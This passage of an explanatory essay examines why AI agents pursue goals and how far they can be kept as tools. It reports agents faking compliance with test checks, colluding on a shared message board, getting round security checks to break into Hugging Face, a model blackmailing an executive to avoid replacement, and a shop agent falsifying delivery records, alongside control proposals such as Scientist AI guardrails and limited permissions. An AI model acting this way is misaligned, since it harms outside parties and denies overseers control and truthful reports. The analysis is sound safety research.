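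The explanation fits the Hugging Face attack less well. OpenAI had told its agents to use one particular flaw and said they would fail if they used another route. The agents tried to look as if they had complied, much as the shop's agent tried to get parcels recorded as delivered. OpenAI had not asked for a pass obtained by fraud, and many of the agents knew this, although the instructions arguably made passing part of the task by mentioning failure.

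Training could explain this gap. Reinforcement learning may have taught the agents to try to pass checks. Training could also explain why the agents helped one another without any user asking them to. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have applied that training in cases where it wasn't appropriate, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Without a study of the training, it is only a reasonable guess that the agents had acquired a lasting goal of helping their peers.

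Others think the models are role-playing. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra for the magazine Noema, Archer (2026) describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun. On this view, a model that finds an executive's secret in its inbox just before he replaces the model will continue the story as a thriller. The agents' exclamations on discovering one another ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board") do read like dialogue.

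Archer and Suhendra also think that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine with enough general intelligence to overpower people but not enough to see when carrying out an order literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question its plan. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence, though they accept that the models pose risks.

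But an agent can understand what people want and still not do it. Some of the agents in July questioned whether the attack was ethical or within their task, then continued. Archer and Suhendra could reply that such doubts are also part of the plot, but then reasoning of this kind can't count for or against their view. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether or not that view is right.

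One of Anthropic's results also counts against the idea that models were only performing for the testers. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was a test. This is weaker evidence against role-play in general, since a fictional character also believes the story is real.

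The remaining explanation is that people were negligent and that talk of rogue machines hides this. A good deal of evidence supports it. According to Wijk and colleagues, by 26 June agents had obtained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems and were using it to leave messages. On 4 July their activity overloaded the system. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the system with a fresh copy and resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, new agents had found ways to communicate through it again. AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

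Both organisations could have prevented much of what happened, and they are responsible for it. But their negligence is compatible with the other explanations, because it explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face but not why they attacked it in particular. To explain that, we still need to know what the agents were looking for.

### Changing what the agents' actions achieve

The causal test is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The agent that did most to organise the early work on fooling the scorer came close to undergoing this test by accident. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and those that ran the practice programs, so that the group could replace the impossible programs with easier ones. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

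The agent's behaviour suggests that it was aiming for a passing score and saw the attack as one way to get it. An agent that hacked out of habit, or wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake, would have had no reason to stop when this one did. The evidence is weak, though, because the transcript ends soon afterwards, and the agent may have run out of budget or stopped for some other reason.

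A proper experiment would repeat the test and truthfully tell the agents that nobody would read the record of their work. Agents that wanted only to pass would hand in the answers they had worked out and stop, while agents that wanted to do what OpenAI had asked would report that the task was impossible. If the agents attacked Hugging Face anyway, they would have to want something else, such as to help the group or to gain access to as many computers as possible.

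Other changes would distinguish assigned goals from trained ones. If the agents were carrying out their task too literally, a clear rule against attacking outsiders should stop them, as the clearer shutdown instruction stopped Gemini. If training had taught them to chase scores, they should do so across many unrelated tasks, even when the user says the score doesn't matter. If they were playing a role, they should behave differently when the testers rewrite the same situation in dull administrative language or give them a different character.

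These experiments would need some care, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well whenever that served the goal. So researchers also need evidence from inside the model and from its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs strengthened the behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

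The evidence so far best supports the view that present systems do pursue goals, but that these goals usually lie close to the task they were given. Systems sometimes pursue them for days and with great ingenuity, and they adopt means that nobody approved. The agents' concern for scores and for one another suggests that they may also have goals beyond the task, but no experiment has yet shown a model carrying a goal from task to task against its users' instructions.

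### If the goal was assigned and the means were not

The source of the agents' goal made no difference to the staff of Hugging Face. When a security check blocked the agents' next step, the agents looked for a way around it, as a strategic hazard does. An agent can search just as carefully when someone else has given it the goal as when the goal is its own.

The source of the goal matters more to people who want to prevent the next attack. Some researchers find it reassuring if models take their goals from the prompt, because people can then write limits into the prompt and say that those limits take priority. They regard a model that adopts whatever goal it receives as a powerful and dangerous tool, and one that brings its own goal to every task as a dangerous agent. The shutdown experiments give this view some support, since one clear sentence was enough to change the models' behaviour.

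Others reply that the danger doesn't require a lasting goal. A capable agent can work out afresh, with each difficult task, that access, money and staying switched on would help, and nobody can list every forbidden means in advance. Events in July partly support them. OpenAI's instructions had already limited the agents to a single route, but the agents put enormous effort into getting round that limit, so a rule in the prompt helps only if the model gives it more weight than success.

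An assigned goal ends with the task, so an agent has less reason to gather power for the distant future. Early on 12 July, many of OpenAI's agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main organisers of the attack, and the activity soon died down. But the work had already passed from one agent to another. The agent that started the message board had a limited budget and handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time. After 13 July, another group of agents found the board and adopted some of the methods described there. None of these agents needed a goal that outlasted its own task, because each new one received a similar task and could read what the others had left.

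## Whether advanced AI can be kept a tool

If the danger comes from systems with goals, one remedy is to build advanced AI that has no goals and leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute's researchers were trying to work out how to give a superhuman agent safe goals, and he complained that they had neglected the option of a superhuman tool.

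### Report the plan or carry it out

Karnofsky's model was the route planner Google Maps. He thought that a far more capable AI could also display its plans for people to use or ignore, and he sketched a program for it in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In simplified form it runs:

```
goal = what the user seems to want
for each possible action:
    outcome = predicted result of the action
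    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
report the action with the highest score
```

Suppose a shop manager asks such a program how to get a parcel to a customer by noon. The program gives a bicycle courier a 95 percent chance of success and a van 80 percent, so it displays the bicycle option. The manager remembers that the parcel contains a large mirror and books the van, and the program does nothing to change her mind.

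If a programmer changed "report" to "do" in the last line, the program would book the bicycle itself. If it also reran with the same goal whenever new information came in, it would find another courier if the first one had a puncture. It would then be an agent, although the lines that predict and score had not changed. Karnofsky accepted in his discussion with Tallinn that this conversion would probably be easy, but he argued that people would be safer if they didn't make it.

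Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, thought the last line made less difference than it seemed to. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also from 2012, he pointed out that no program can check every possible action. Even a route planner needs a method for guessing which roads are worth considering. A program that plans for the whole world would need a method for generating good plans, and its answer would depend on which plans that method could easily produce as well as on the user's goal.

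He used Rubik's Cube to illustrate how much invention this might take. Mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. To do this, they had to do original research and write new software. A planner that was better than people at such problems would have to do the same. It would therefore already be using powerful and poorly understood abilities before it reported anything.

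Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the reports. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. Programmers could ask for plans that people understand, but the program might then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, because it predicts that he will then end his life, which removes the disease at no cost.

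Karnofsky's program as he wrote it would not do this, because it scores each action as if the user had already decided to take it, so the wording of the report doesn't affect the score. If programmers let the system choose its words based on their effects, it becomes an agent, even if it can only answer questions. They could avoid that by keeping the explanation out of the scoring, but the system would still produce plans that work for reasons nobody can follow.

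People can sometimes test a plan without understanding it. A laboratory can make a proposed protein and try it on cells, and a simple program can check a long mathematical proof line by line. But the only real test of a plan to rescue a country's banks is to carry it out. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for plans like this, and these are also the plans on which people would most want superhuman advice. He concluded that the builders of a planning tool would need most of the skills required to build a safe agent, not that such a tool was the wrong design.

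### Why agents might win anyway

Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a set of tools because most software already advises people and lets them decide. Yudkowsky replied that people notice only the software that interacts with them. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen developed Yudkowsky's reply into a general argument that agents will outcompete tools.

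One obstacle to keeping AI a tool is economic, because a company gains more by removing human approval as machines get faster. Suppose a job takes 200 actions, and a machine needs two seconds for each while a person needs 30 seconds to approve it. The machine alone finishes in less than seven minutes, but with approvals the job takes an hour and 47 minutes. If a new model is ten times as fast, the machine alone needs 40 seconds, but the job with approvals still takes an hour and 41 minutes.

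From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and human operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, within limits that engineers had set and with operators able to take over.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose actions can also choose what to learn from. Suppose the heaviest parcel that a courier accepts could be any of 1,024 weights. A system that asks about the middle weight, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, finds the limit in ten questions. A system that learns from records of random parcels needs about 1,500 records on average, because it must see both the heaviest accepted weight and the lightest refused one. The same skill helps an agent decide how long to think about a problem or when to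 look something up.

For some years the evidence seemed to go against this second argument, because the most capable language models learned mainly by predicting text they had not chosen. Developers have since relied more on rewarding models for sequences of actions that solve a problem. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* credits this approach with breaking records in programming and scientific reasoning. On one test of real software engineering, the best score rose from 2 percent to 71.7 percent during 2024, though developers also made other improvements that year. A tool could get part of the same advantage by identifying the most informative question and leaving a person to ask it, but waiting for that person would again slow it down.

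By contrast, the engineer Eric Drexler expected in 2019 that advanced AI would take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might draft several plans for a new clinic, another might look for flaws in them, and people would then choose a plan. Services could even improve AI itself, with one proposing designs and another testing them. Some services would act and plan within their tasks, but Drexler thought people could have all the abilities of a superintelligent agent without building one.

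Drexler's account shows that general ability does not require a single system with a general goal, but it does not settle whether companies will keep the services separate. If one general model can do the work of fifty services more cheaply, companies have a reason to use it. And if someone connects the services in a loop, the combined system may pursue a goal that none of the individual services has.

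### What people have deployed

*How are AI agents used?*, the study of agent software cited earlier, allows a rough test of both predictions. It covers 177,436 functions that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The study calls these functions tools, in the programmer's sense of something an agent can call on, and sorts them into three types. Perception functions read data, reasoning functions analyse it, and action functions change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance.

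| Type of function | Share of functions published | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Only about a third of the functions act on the world, but users download these far more than the others. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 percent among functions published by registered companies. This is what we would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

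The figures fit Drexler's prediction less well. About 86 percent of the published functions are narrow and resemble the separate services he predicted. One, for example, only searches for concert tickets. But the other 14 percent, which let an agent use a web browser or run any code, account for 45 percent of downloads. Even with the narrow functions, a general model usually decides when to use each one, so the planning stays in one place.

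Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The study could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages to download records, and it counted installations, not what agents did afterwards. Software development and other computing work accounted for about 90 percent of downloads, and programmers can often test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, so hospitals and courts may not adopt agents as quickly. Payments are an early exception, as the number of packages that can make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

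Companies have moved towards AI systems that act, but many still supervise them closely. The study cites a survey in which 68 percent of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### An AI that only explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, told TIME that people do not need agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed an alternative that they call Scientist AI. It starts from an analysis of agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

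- Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with total paralysis may be very intelligent but has almost none.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing in the evidence favours either. A chess program prefers winning to losing, while a program trained only to estimate probabilities has no such preference.

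Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to cause the loss of control they fear, so removing any one would prevent most forms of it. They want to keep the intelligence, eliminate the goal-directedness and, as a further precaution, allow the system only to give probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in an overview for Bengio's non-profit LawZero, describe the underlying idea as separating understanding, however deep, from any preference about what happens in the world.

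The design has two components. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight according to how simple it is and how well it predicts the data:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

P(answer | question) = Σ (weight of each theory × P(answer | question, theory))

The weights add up to one, so the machine averages over all plausible theories instead of using only the best one. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and a predictor that forecasts the consequences. Suppose the leading theory has a weight of 80 percent and gives the patch a 1 percent chance of causing a serious failure, while a rival theory has a weight of 20 percent and puts that chance at 60 percent. A system that used only the leading theory would report 1 percent.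 The average is nearly 13 percent, which might be high enough to stop the patch.

The system must also learn from human writing without picking up the writers' aims. It therefore treats a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimates separately whether the sentence is true. If a company states that its product is safe, the training data record that the company said so and when, and the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

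Bengio and colleagues also expect the preference for simple theories to discourage hidden goals. If a theory needs ten extra bits to encode instructions for a secret agent, its weight falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and it falls further if the instructions make its predictions worse. This calculation assumes that the extra bits don't improve predictions, which is hard to guarantee when so much of the data describes people pursuing goals. They reply that a system can model an agent without becoming one, but they acknowledge that the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

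LawZero began work in June 2025 with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. By January 2026 he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, but admitted that most leading laboratories were still focused on building agents, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

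The main result since then is a mathematical argument, announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that training under stated conditions would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument relies on "consequence invariance", which means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in training would push it to do so.

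A proof of this kind applies to a real system only as far as the system meets the proof's conditions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on small, specialised theories. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet and notes that designs of this kind depart significantly from how leading models are usually trained. A company that adopted Scientist AI could no longer use some of what it knows about making models capable.

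### Forecasts that change the future

Even a predictor with no goals can affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers will leave their money in it if the published chance of failure is below 20 percent, and will rush to withdraw it otherwise. The bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if they leave their money in and a 95 percent chance if they rush to withdraw it. Forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent would then both be accurate, and whichever one the predictor gave would largely decide whether the bank failed.

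Consequence invariance removes any reward for choosing the forecast that causes the panic, but it does not determine which forecast is correct. To determine that, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. If customers would stay calm without seeing it, the answer is 5 percent, and it remains accurate after publication.

This does not always work. A weaker bank might have a 30 percent chance of failing even if nobody published a forecast, and publishing that figure would start the panic. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer could do harm, and withholding the answer if so. But if the system publishes forecasts for every bank except one, that bank's customers may well guess why.

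The imagined world must also fit what the system has learned. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If the system is certain that people read its forecasts, it assigns a probability of zero to a world in which nobody reads them, and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so any hidden agent could choose whichever answer suited it. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

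These measures address the concern that a predictor would use its forecasts to steer the world. An honest forecast could still cause a bank run, which is one of the harms that remain even if the AI is only a tool.

### A user who adds the loop

A user can turn Scientist AI into an agent, much like Karnofsky's program, by putting it in an agent loop and asking it at each step what an agent would do next to achieve some goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could happen deliberately or by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from building the predictor into an agent.

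Such an agent would still be safer in one respect than an agent built on a present-day model. The user would have typed its goal and could edit it, and the predictor would have no aims of its own to add. But the system as a whole would not be a tool, even though the predictor inside it would be. Preventing a shutdown might still be an accurate answer to the question of what would get more parcels delivered.

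Bengio and colleagues would therefore use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that a question, answer or action will cause harm, and block it if that chance is above a threshold. The guardrail would take into account every plausible reading of a safety rule, so it could reject an action that is harmless on one reading but dangerous on another. They also want to use it on agents that other people have built, and they say it must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

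The threshold has to account for how many actions the agent will take. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 0.1 percent chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 500 independent actions just below that limit, the chance of at least one serious harm is about 39 percent. An agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look safe, so the guardrail needs to evaluate the whole plan. The guardrail also protects nobody if the person running the system removes it. Bengio and colleagues say preventing misuse will also take laws, treaties and tight security around the system.

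### How much autonomy to allow

Since someone can always add the loop that turns a tool into an agent, people have to decide how far to let agents act alone. In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They ranked systems by how much control a person gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which developer-written functions to run and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code by itself. In their view, the risk to people increases with each level.

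One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Officers compared the report with other information and found that it was wrong. Software could have made the same comparison, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. No machine in this case had a goal, so the argument for keeping people involved does not depend on whether agents develop misaligned goals.

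Defenders of agents reply that people also make mistakes, and that some decisions cannot wait for a person, such as the emergency braking that would have prevented the Uber crash of 2018. They also expect great benefits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, points to the possibility of curing disease or solving climate change, according to TIME. They also argue that attackers will use agents whatever careful developers do, and even Bengio and colleagues think that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one.

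The brake and Google's cooling system are good arguments for letting machines act alone in narrow jobs, within fixed limits. They are weak arguments for an agent that can write and run any code. The hope of curing disease is not a decisive reason to build such an agent either, because Bengio's proposal is meant to speed up the same research, with people carrying out the experiments. The argument about attackers is harder to answer. It suggests that one company's refusal would achieve little, which is a reason for common rules as well as for building agents. In a 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio called for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

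Most practical proposals fall between a pure tool and full autonomy. One is to give agents only bounded tasks. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate an agent whose knowledge and actions are limited to one field, such as driving or drug discovery, although several narrow agents might still collude. This protection is weaker when a company uses a general model for a narrow job, because the model keeps its broad knowledge even though the software around it limits its task.

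Human approval takes much less time if people reserve it for actions that matter. In the job with 200 actions, suppose that only ten involve spending money or doing something irreversible. Approving those ten takes five minutes, compared with an hour and 40 minutes for all 200. *How are AI agents used?* suggests requiring a person to authenticate actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. However, it is hard to identify the important actions in advance. If the shop required its manager to approve every payment but let the agent mark parcels as delivered on its own, she would never see the falsified records.

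Limited permissions, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, do not depend on anyone noticing a suspicious request. But an agent that cannot edit the delivery record may still pressure a courier to falsify it. Permissions work best with narrow functions, because a developer can allow an agent to read a calendar while forbidding it to send money. They work less well with a web browser, through which an agent can do almost anything its user can do online. A shop would do better to give its agent a separate account with limited permissions than to let it browse while logged in as the manager, which gives it all of her access.

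Someone also has to keep track of new permissions, and agents are now helping to create the functions that need them. The study found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of the function packages published in January 2025 and 62 percent of those published in February 2026. If an agent can write a new function and start using it without a person's approval, its original list of permissions no longer limits what it can do.
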